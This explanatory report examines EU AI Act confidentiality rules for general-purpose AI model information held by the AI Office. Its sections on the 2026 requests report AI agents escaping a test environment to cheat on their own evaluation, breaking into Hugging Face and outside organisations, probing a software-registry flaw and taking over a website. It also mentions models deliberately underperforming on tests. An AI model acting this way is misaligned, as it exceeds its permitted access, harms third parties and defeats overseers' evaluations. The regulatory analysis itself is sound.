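# EU AI Office confidentiality rules and the sharing of general-purpose AI model information with foreign governments

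## What does the EU AI Office learn about general-purpose AI models?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern finished AI products, such as software that ranks job applicants, and national authorities enforce most of those rules. A separate chapter covers the large models on which companies build such products. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce that chapter, and it does so through the AI Office, which is part of its digital department. The AI Office has no legal existence apart from the Commission. The Act defines references to the Office as references to the Commission, so a company that sends a file to the Office has given it to the Commission.

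Some of these files contain information that AI companies share with almost nobody outside the company. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to keep them confidential, though its last paragraph lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in third countries (states outside the EU) under a confidentiality arrangement. What a foreign government could gain from such an exchange depends on what the AI Office holds.

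### The models and the companies behind them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Under a rough test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of a computer. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) presented the guidelines as a complement to the industry code discussed below.

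Some models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, are subject to extra safety requirements because of their capabilities or reach. A model is presumed to be in this group once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The provider, meaning the company that places the model on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

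The duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and few of the companies that can pay for training on this scale are European. In August 2026, Euractiv journalists asked the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral) whether the Commission had contacted them. Only Mistral, which is French, is based in the EU. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) makes the same point in its headline. Chinese companies matter chiefly through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are testing several of them alongside American and European ones. A provider from outside the EU must generally appoint a representative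 in the EU, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for the authorities. So a foreign government that asks Brussels for a file will often be asking about a company from its own territory or that company's main foreign rivals.

Suppose a developer in California trains a language model with 300 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this model takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it over the threshold. The developer wants to sell access to the model in Europe. It has signed the Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025 and which providers may voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties, and it will file a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) with the AI Office. The Office will already know that the model exists, because the threshold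 notification comes first, possibly months before the public hears about the model.

### Technical documentation

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation and keep it current. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. Some of these are harmless, namely the model's intended tasks, release date, licence, and types of input and output. Others are closer to trade secrets. The provider must record the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices, where the training data came from and how staff selected and cleaned it, and the computing power, time and energy used in training. For a systemic-risk model, the documentation also covers evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts by testers to make the model misbehave) and later adjustments to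 the model's behaviour.

The Code turns this list into a template, the Model Documentation Form. The form marks who each entry is for: the AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build products on the model. These readers can get different levels of detail about the same item. The AI Office can ask the Californian developer for the model's parameter count to two significant figures, while a company building on the model gets a broad range.

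None of this arrives by itself. The developer fills in the form and keeps it, and the AI Office has to ask. Under the Code, such a request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what the Office strictly needs at the time. It follows that the Commission may never have seen the documentation of a given model, even though the law obliges the provider to have it ready. Providers of free and open-source models escape this documentation duty altogether, unless the model has systemic risk. (Providers must also publish a summary of their training data, but that is open to everybody.)

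### The Framework and the Model Report

Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. It does not specify what providers must write down. That detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code, which is also why providers send the AI Office their most revealing documents without being asked.

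The Safety and Security Framework describes how a company manages risk across its models. It sets out the capability levels at which the company would consider a risk too high, the safeguards planned for each level, a forecast of when its models will reach the next level, and the names of the internal bodies that make the decisions. A signatory gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the Framework, and of each update, within five business days of confirming it. Much of the content resembles the safety policies that large American developers already publish, so the sensitive part is mostly what the unredacted copy includes and the published policy leaves out.

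The Model Report covers a single model and is a more sensitive document. The Californian developer must describe how it trained the model and how the model behaves. It must then justify the release by explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, with what safety margin, and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. The Code specifies four risks for every such assessment: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation of people. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes the safeguards and their known limits, the protection against theft, and, at a high level, any techniques the developer plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months that would significantly affect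 the risks. Reports from outside evaluators are included too.

A competitor would most want the development plans, but a foreign security service would probably find the samples and the list of known limits more useful. A record of a failed safeguard test is close to instructions for bypassing that safeguard.

The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the market. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it submits an interim version. In the copy sent to the AI Office, a signatory may redact only what the national security laws that apply to it require it to withhold. For an American company those are US laws, so the US government can, at least in principle, keep some passages from the AI Office. After release, the developer updates the report when it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds, and at least every six months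 for its most capable models.

### Serious-incident reports

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 55, every provider of a systemic-risk model must report such incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", even if no one has requested the information.

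The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to file an initial report after a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and fifteen after the remaining kinds of harm. It then files updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports cover the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model involved, the evidence that the model was the cause, and an analysis of the root cause. The final report in particular may explain exactly how a safeguard failed.

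It is less clear when the duty to report a serious incident begins. The definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 is about models, and many recent cases involve agents, which are programs built on a model that carry out actions as well as answer questions. The European Commission notes in its guidance on the Act that "AI agent" has no legal definition, though an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and amount to a system. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points to a lower tier in the Code, under which signatories must also consider "near misses", a term absent from the Act, when they identify risks, reassess their Framework and update a Model Report. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss some months later, from a revised Model Report, without ever receiving a separate report on it. The paper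 also cites a recital meant to make companies less reluctant to file, which says that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing".

### Answers to requests, and access to the model itself

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation described so far, plus any further information it needs to check compliance. The law doesn't list what this further information includes, so the answers can be more sensitive than anything on a standard form. They might include internal emails about a release decision or the layout of the network on which a company tests its models. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of its request, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

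The most far-reaching form of disclosure is access to the model itself. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. The Commission's procedural rules of August 2026 govern how these evaluations run and who takes part. Companies also give access voluntarily. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* mentions that Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before the Article 92 power took effect. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had received access.

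Both powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The duties had applied since 2 August 2025, and until the powers arrived the AI Office relied on cooperation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an official explanation written before the powers took effect, calls this cooperation "technical compliance dialogues". It describes them as the first tool of choice, with the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Much of what the Office knows therefore probably comes from conversations and documents obtained without a formal request. Since August, the Commission has also been able to impose sanctions. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's alert, lists corrective measures among the Commission's new powers, and a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.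 The EU has been postponing other parts of the Act, but according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

### Providers outside the Code

The Commission published its first list of the Code's signatories in August 2025. It included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Canadian company Cohere, and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but no Chinese developers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Shortly before August 2026, the Commission said that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models had signed the Code and were implementing it.

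A company that does not sign the Code of Practice has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. It does not have the code's ready-made format for doing so, and the AI Office does not automatically receive the information that signatories send.

| Material | Signatory of the Code | Provider outside the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold | Automatic, within two weeks | The same |
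| Technical documentation | On request | On request |
| Safety and Security Framework | Automatic, within five business days | No set document; the Commission must ask how the company manages risk |
| Model Report | Automatic, by release | No set document; the Commission must ask for the risk assessment |
| Serious-incident report | Automatic, on the Code's deadlines | Automatic, "without undue delay" |
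| Further information (Article 91) | On request | On request |
| Access to the model (Article 92) | On request | On request |

The guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company that has not signed the Code compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. They also warn that the AI Office may send such a company more requests for information and model access, because it will understand less about how the company complies. If the Californian developer had refused to sign, the AI Office might therefore have no Model Report on release day but more information a year later than if the developer had signed. It is hard to predict whether a signatory or a non-signatory would end up revealing more.

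### The requests of 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions on Article 55. EU competition procedure uses a similar term, and there a company can be fined for ignoring a formal decision but not for ignoring a simple request. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar process for the AI Office's requests, in which the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a new one, and a company that still doesn't reply risks a fine.

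Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used the letters to ask how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. She named no companies. Only some developers of the most advanced models had received a request, because the Office was already in close dialogue with the others. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data.

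A Model Report should address protection against theft, outside evaluation and monitoring. If the Commission still had to ask about them, the addressees had either filed no report or filed one that did not satisfy the Office. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which may explain some of the gaps in the Office's information.

A second set of questions followed two accidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the models had exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, and that they did so to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during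 testing. By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from both companies, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), published on 14 October, reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient.

It is unclear how new these October requests were. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Virkkunen's speech in Dublin on 14 October, in which she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August. But sources for a later Bloomberg report said that requests sent in October sought more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's account is more specific and is consistent with a separate round of letters.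 *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that report and states that, as of early December 2026, the Commission had received replies from both companies and was assessing them, and that formal proceedings might open in December or January.

Lawyers dispute whether the Commission may request this information at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of the Euronews article, cites Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who considers it a stretch to treat an agent that escapes from a test as one that its developer has put into service. An unnamed Commission official said that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that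 the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If Scannell is right, the Commission cannot compel answers about a model that a company is still testing or keeps for its own use, and what it learns about the most advanced systems depends on what companies choose to tell it. Under the official's reading, the Office could compel answers about such a model, but only after it had escaped and affected the EU market.

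### What does not reach the AI Office

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained after the Hugging Face incident that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He also called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). However, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) confirms that OpenAI did notify the Office, and argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The complaint is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the regulator knew nothing. It may have more to do with confidentiality, since a report to the AI Office does not automatically reach members of the European Parliament, who may well learn of an incident from a blog post when officials have already been notified.

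Other cases support Benifei better. Outside security researchers said that in May 2026 OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the matter and was in contact with OpenAI, which had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may read "serious incident" rather narrowly.

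Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a German-language website and used it as a chat forum. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying on 7 September that an incident report from OpenAI had arrived. Hennis took this to mean a report about the website, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported that incident. The spokesperson may have meant the Hugging Face report. Euractiv's account deserves more weight because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents, but outsiders cannot check it because the reports are confidential.

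Staff numbers also limit what the Office learns. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A Model Report with its samples, external evaluations and updates is long, and several companies release new models every few months, so staff may not have closely studied everything the Commission holds.

The Office has other sources. One is its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who sign declarations of confidentiality. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, and Euronews reported that the experts were worried that many incidents go unreported. Since the summer, people who work with AI providers have also been able to report suspected violations through a secure whistleblower tool.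 The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced the tool along with a channel for companies that build on other firms' models.

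## What must the AI Office keep confidential?

Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including everything the AI Office learns about a model, whether from a document or in a conversation. The article does not define confidential information or list the documents that must stay secret, so whether the Commission may disclose a given sentence of a Model Report depends mostly on other law: the EU treaties, a directive on trade secrets, and court judgments about an Austrian banking cartel and a German investment fraud.

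### Who is bound, and what they must protect

Paragraph 1, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), binds the Commission, national market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that certify high-risk AI products before sale). It also binds "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". This last group matters for general-purpose models because the AI Office relies on outsiders such as the experts on its Scientific Panel and contractors who test models. A journalist who receives a leaked file is not applying the Act, so the paragraph does not bind them. It probably does not bind a foreign regulator either, which is one reason the Act requires a confidentiality arrangement before the Commission shares anything with one.

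The duty covers information that these people obtain "in carrying out their tasks and activities", whether or not they formally requested it. This includes documents that a company hands over voluntarily and remarks that its staff make in a meeting. That is important because the AI Office relied on cooperation during its first year of supervision.

Everyone bound by the paragraph must protect five interests in particular:

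- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- information classified under EU or national law

Only the first interest on the list belongs to the company. Suppose the Californian developer's Model Report contains a sample in which the model gives usable advice on growing a dangerous virus. Even if the developer agreed to publish the sample, the Commission would still have to consider public security. The rule can also limit what the AI Office tells the company. If the Office has written its own questions for an evaluation, it has to keep them from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to answer them.

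*Recital 167* gives a reason for these rules, though the Act's recitals only explain its articles and are not binding. It states that confidentiality should ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities. It lists trade secrets among the things to protect but does not mention making companies more willing to share information. This gives a court some reason to read Article 78 as a rule about how authorities handle files, and less reason to read it as a right of companies to withhold them.

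### Requests, security and deletion

Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk AI systems pose and to exercise their powers. The drafters seem to have had finished products in mind, since the paragraph refers to systems rather than models and cites the EU's general law on product checks. Article 91, which the AI Office relies on when it asks about models, is looser, allowing requests for further information that is "necessary" to assess compliance.

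The Code of Practice uses both standards. Its *Transparency Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, applies the stricter one to items on the documentation form and the looser one to any additional information. The difference probably matters little, because EU law already forbids disproportionate requests. But a company could cite paragraph 2 if the Office asked for every internal email about a model when it needed only those about the release decision.

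The limit applies only to requests. Signatories of the Code send the AI Office their Model Report, the most sensitive document, without being asked, so the limit does not cover it.

The Office must protect the information it holds with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures. The Act does not specify a technical standard or require an outside audit. The level of protection should depend on who might want the information, and foreign intelligence services would be interested in a description of how a leading developer guards its model. Article 78 does not give the developer a right to inspect the Commission's defences before submitting the report.

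The Office must also delete data as soon as it no longer needs the data for the purpose for which they were obtained. There is no fixed period for this, whereas signatories of the Code keep each version of their documentation for ten years after the model's release. The AI Office could argue that an old Model Report stays useful for as long as it supervises the model's successors, and the developer could reply that the report was only about the old model. The paragraph does not require the Office to tell the developer when it has deleted a file, so this dispute may never arise.

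### Whom the Commission must consult

Paragraph 3 requires consultation before disclosure only in limited cases, and does not give everyone who supplies information a general right to be consulted. It covers information that national authorities have exchanged in confidence with each other or with the Commission. Before disclosing it, the recipient must consult the national authority that supplied it and the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system. This duty applies when police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use certain high-risk systems (those for biometrics, law enforcement, or migration and border control) and disclosure would jeopardise public and national security.

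These conditions probably limit the consultation of both the national authorities and the deployer, because the rest of the paragraph is entirely about police and migration authorities. But the sentence is badly drafted, and the conditions could be read as limiting only the consultation of the deployer, which would give national authorities a general right to be consulted.

A Spanish company might build a face-recognition tool on the Californian developer's model and sell it to the police. If the Spanish market surveillance authority then sends the AI Office a confidential file about the tool, and disclosing the file would endanger security, paragraph 3 requires the Commission to consult that authority and the police first. The Commission does not need the authority's consent, and it does not have to consult the developer, even if half the file is about the developer's model. Paragraph 3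 does not apply when the developer sends a Model Report directly to the AI Office, because the information does not come from a national authority.

So the paragraph protects authorities rather than providers, and its strongest protection is for police and migration authorities that develop their own systems. Their technical documentation must stay on their premises, and only officials with the right security clearance may read it. Article 78 has no equivalent rule for Model Reports, although a leaked report on a leading model could do more damage than leaked documentation for a border-control system.

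### How model documentation comes under Article 78

Two provisions in the chapter on general-purpose models refer to these rules. Article 53(7), which appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires that "any information or documentation obtained pursuant to this Article, including trade secrets" be treated in line with Article 78. *Article 55* ends with the same sentence for systemic-risk models. Together they cover the technical documentation, the risk assessments and the reports of serious incidents. There is no such sentence for answers to requests under Article 91 or access to a model under Article 92, but Article 78 still applies because the AI Office obtains this information in carrying out its tasks.

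Article 53 also obliges providers to give documentation to companies that build products on their models. Because Article 53(7) does not name a recipient, it seems to bind those companies too, and the Code describes their copies of the documentation as subject to the safeguards of Articles 53(7) and 78. Article 78 itself applies to those "involved in the application" of the Act, and it is less clear that this includes a start-up that buys access to a model. A cautious provider would put a confidentiality clause in the contract.

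The Code adds little to the AI Office's confidentiality duties. Its introductory note repeats that recipients of the documentation form must respect confidentiality and have adequate cybersecurity. The note omits the duty to delete, but that duty still binds the Commission because a voluntary code cannot release it from a regulation. For the same reason, a company that refuses to sign the Code gets the same legal protection as a signatory.

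### The starting date and the 2026 amendments

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 113 makes 2 August 2026 the general starting date for the Act, but point (b) lists Article 78 among the provisions that apply a year earlier. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which copies the EU's consolidated text, has the current wording of Article 113. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, a page on a widely used site about the Act, wrongly gives 2 August 2026 in its heading, probably because Article 78 sits in Chapter IX, most of which did start in 2026. The duties for general-purpose models also began on 2 August 2025, so Article 78 has covered the documentation providers owe since those duties began.

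The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July and in force since 27 July, makes 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act. None changes Article 78, and the one that rewrites parts of Article 113 does not change point (b). Holistic AI's *Article 78*, which was checked against the consolidated version, also describes the text as unchanged since its adoption.

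The Omnibus did add confidentiality rules for a different set of files, those on finished AI systems. It extends the AI Office's powers over these systems, including most of those that a company builds on its own model, such as the Californian developer's chatbot. Under the new Article 75a(8), the Office may use information it collects with these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. When it publishes a decision about such a system, it must take account of the company's interest in protecting confidential information. For systems that form part of very large online platforms, a recital adds that the Commission needs the company's agreement to use information from an AI Act case to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, or vice versa.

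The limit in Article 75a(8) does not cover information about the underlying model. If the developer submitted the same test results twice, once about the chatbot and once about the model, this explicit limit on use would apply only to the chatbot file. For the model file, the closest equivalent in Article 78 is the duty to delete data that has served its purpose.

### When is information confidential?

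Article 78 requires authorities to protect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law". For the Commission, the most important such law is Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It forbids members of the EU institutions, officials and other staff from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies, their business relations and their costs. The duty continues after they leave their jobs. As treaty law, Article 339 ranks above the AI Act. It already applied to the AI Office before August 2025, and covered, for instance, what companies told officials in confidence during negotiations on the Code.

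The Treaty does not define professional secrecy either. The usual definition comes from *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (T-198/03), a judgment of 2006. The Commission had fined eight Austrian banks for running a cartel, and one of them tried to stop it from publishing part of the decision. The court held that information falls under professional secrecy if it meets three conditions:

1. Only a limited number of people know it.
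2. Its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm to the person who provided it or to others.
3. The interests that disclosure would harm are, objectively, worth protecting.

The last condition involves weighing those interests against the public interest in open government. The bank lost because the court saw no reason to protect a company's wish to hide details of conduct for which the Commission had fined it.

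The Court of Justice held in *Baumeister* (C-15/16) in 2018 that not everything in a financial supervisor's file is automatically confidential. Ewald Baumeister had lost money in a fraud at a German investment firm and asked the financial regulator, BaFin, for its documents on the firm. EU law on investment firms bound BaFin to professional secrecy, but the Court held that information is confidential only if it is not public and its disclosure is likely to harm the interests of the person who provided it, the interests of others, or the proper functioning of the supervisory system. The Court added that business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless the company shows that they are still essential to its commercial position.

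*Baumeister* is about financial law, so it applies to the AI Office only by analogy. The analogy is good because the AI Office and the financial regulator both depend on large amounts of information from the companies they supervise. The *Bank Austria* test requires serious harm, while the *Baumeister* test requires only ordinary harm and also counts harm to the regulator's own work.

Directive (EU) 2016/943 defines trade secrets separately. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have easy access to it. It must also have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Professional secrecy can protect information without commercial value, so the Commission may still be barred from disclosing information that is not a trade secret.

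Article 78 also makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the directive, which are freedom of expression (including press freedom), the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest, certain disclosures by workers to their representatives, and the protection of another legitimate interest that the law recognises. It is unclear what the exception means for the AI Office. In the directive, it protects people against lawsuits by trade secret owners, so it would help a newspaper that published evidence of a cover-up. An official who gave the newspaper the documents would still be subject to Article 339, which contains no such exception.

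### Three items from a Model Report

The tests apply to each passage separately and can give very different results for items in the same report. Suppose the Californian developer's report states that the model scored 61% on a test of laboratory work with dangerous viruses, describes how the company guards the model against theft, and gives the amount of computation used in training as 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

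The virus score is the hardest to classify. If the developer published it when it released the model, as large developers often do, it is no longer secret and so is not confidential. If not, few people know the score, but the harm from disclosure is doubtful. A single percentage does not help anybody make a weapon, and a rival would learn little from it, though the developer might lose customers or attract unwelcome political attention. Unlike the bank's cartel, a high score is not an offence, so the developer has a better claim to discretion than the bank did. But the public has a strong interest in knowing which models are dangerous, and on balance the bare score is probably not confidential. The AI Office could still argue, following *Baumeister*, that companies would test less thoroughly if it published their results. The questions and answers behind the score may contain the dangerous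 advice itself, and public security is a good reason to withhold them.

The description of the security measures easily passes every test if it is specific. A list of the employees who can copy the model, or of weaknesses the company has not yet repaired, would be valuable to a thief, and the company has a legitimate interest in hiding it. It is debatable whether such a list has commercial value and so counts as a trade secret, but the AI Office must keep the list confidential either way. A general statement that the company encrypts its models would not qualify if the same statement appears in its published safety policy.

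Whether a model's training-compute figure is confidential depends partly on what is already public. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, and a model's presence on it suggests, without proving, that its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Outside researchers may also have published estimates. The exact figure can still reveal more. For example, a rival who also knows that the model has 300 billion parameters can use the usual rule of thumb for training compute to work out that the developer trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, a central design choice that the rival could copy. At release, the figure is therefore probably both confidential and a trade secret, provided that the developer has guarded it and its engineers have not mentioned it at conferences.

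To keep the number confidential after five years, the developer would have to show that the number is still essential to its commercial position, which would be difficult for a model that has long been out of date. The description of the security measures might stay confidential for longer if the company still uses them.

### Does Article 78 favour secrecy over scrutiny?

Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* (Oxford Business Law Blog, July 2025) that Article 78 lets companies obstruct their regulators. In this account, authorities can obtain disclosure only where it is "strictly necessary", while a company need only assert that something is a trade secret. Regulators must then go to court to see the material, and companies can redact or refuse in the meantime. Gauci proposes a presumption in favour of disclosure, secure facilities where experts can examine algorithms,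 and a 30-day limit for companies to justify their claims.

The text does not support the central part of this argument. Gauci quotes Article 78 as requiring that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but those words do not appear in it. Article 78 does limit authorities to requesting data that is "strictly necessary", but this limit applies to all data, secret or not. More importantly, Article 78 binds the people who receive information and gives companies no right to withhold it. Articles 53(7) and 55(3) expressly include trade secrets in the information authorities obtain. A company that defies a formal decision to hand over documents risks a fine. It can challenge the decision in court, but it would have to argue that the request was unlawful or excessive, not just that the documents contain trade secrets.

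Gauci also relies on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, in which a credit-scoring company had cited trade secrets to avoid explaining an automated decision to the person it affected. The Court of Justice held that secrecy does not automatically justify refusal, and that an authority or court must see the disputed information and weigh the interests. Gauci regards this as contradicting Article 78, but the ruling fits the article fairly well, because it requires the secret to be shown to an authority in confidence, as the AI Act already does for general-purpose models.

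A more modest version of the criticism holds, because Article 78 has no procedure for deciding whether a claim of confidentiality is justified. It sets no deadline or standard of proof and does not provide for secure reading rooms. The Commission's procedural rules of August 2026 fill some of these gaps for evaluations and fining cases. Elsewhere, companies have a strong incentive to mark too much as confidential, and the AI Office's small staff has little time to check. The article also has no general provision that lets the Office publish a finding in the public interest, though paragraph 4 preserves duties to issue warnings. Article 78 therefore keeps information from researchers, journalists and members of parliament, who have to rely on the separate law on access to documents.

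### What can a provider do after a leak?

The AI Act sets no fine for an authority that breaks Article 78. A provider whose secrets leak from the AI Office has to rely on general EU law, mainly Article 340 of the Treaty, which requires the EU to compensate for damage caused by its institutions or staff. The provider would have to sue the Commission in the EU's General Court within five years and prove that a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals directly caused actual damage.

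The courts have ordered compensation before for failing to keep information confidential. Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission documents about the company's illegal practices. The Commission passed copies to Roche, which used them to identify Adams, and the Swiss police arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for only half of the damage, because Adams had also been careless. In *Franchet and Byk* (2008), which involved leaks to the press from an EU investigation, two former senior officials of the EU's statistics office received a total of €56,000.

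An AI company would face greater difficulties, mainly with proof. The company's staff, its lawyers and outside evaluators all handle a Model Report before it reaches the Commission, which can point to any of them as the source of a leak. The damage is also hard to measure. If a rival releases a better model a year after the leak, the company must show that the rival used the leaked information and would have done worse without it.

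A company will not usually escape a penalty because of a leak either. Details of Volkswagen's fine appeared in the press before the Commission imposed it in 1998. The court criticised the leak but refused to annul the decision on that ground, because Volkswagen had not shown that the outcome would otherwise have been different.

The trade-secrets directive is more useful against a competitor who knowingly uses the stolen material. National courts can forbid the use, order the destruction of documents and award damages, but their orders have limited effect on a company with no business in the EU. If the leak came from a national authority, the provider would sue in that country's courts. An official who leaks deliberately can face disciplinary action, but this does not compensate the provider.

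None of these remedies makes the information secret again. A provider is much better off when the Commission announces a disclosure in advance, because the provider can then ask the General Court to suspend the decision before anyone has read the document.

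## Who else can read the files during an evaluation or a fining case?

Few people see a Model Report in the AI Office's files until the Commission decides to test the model or fine its provider. Outside experts may run the tests, and a company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from its competitors. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets the rules for both situations and has been in force since 10 August 2026. As of early December, the Commission had not announced a fining case against a model provider, so the rules on access to evidence are untested.

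### How deep the Commission's access can go

Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 is much more specific than the AI Act about access to a model. Besides the source code, which the Act already mentions, the Commission may demand the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware could use to run a copy), access to the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. Evaluators could then stop the model halfway through an answer, read its internal calculations and change them to see what happens. Access may include every level that the provider gives its own employees, and the article's list of forms of access is not exhaustive. The provider must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

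Uuk (2026) supported the list at the draft stage in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Outside testers usually interact with a model only as a customer would, and a model may deliberately underperform on a test. Uuk cites METR, an evaluation organisation that tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and warned that its set-up could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance.

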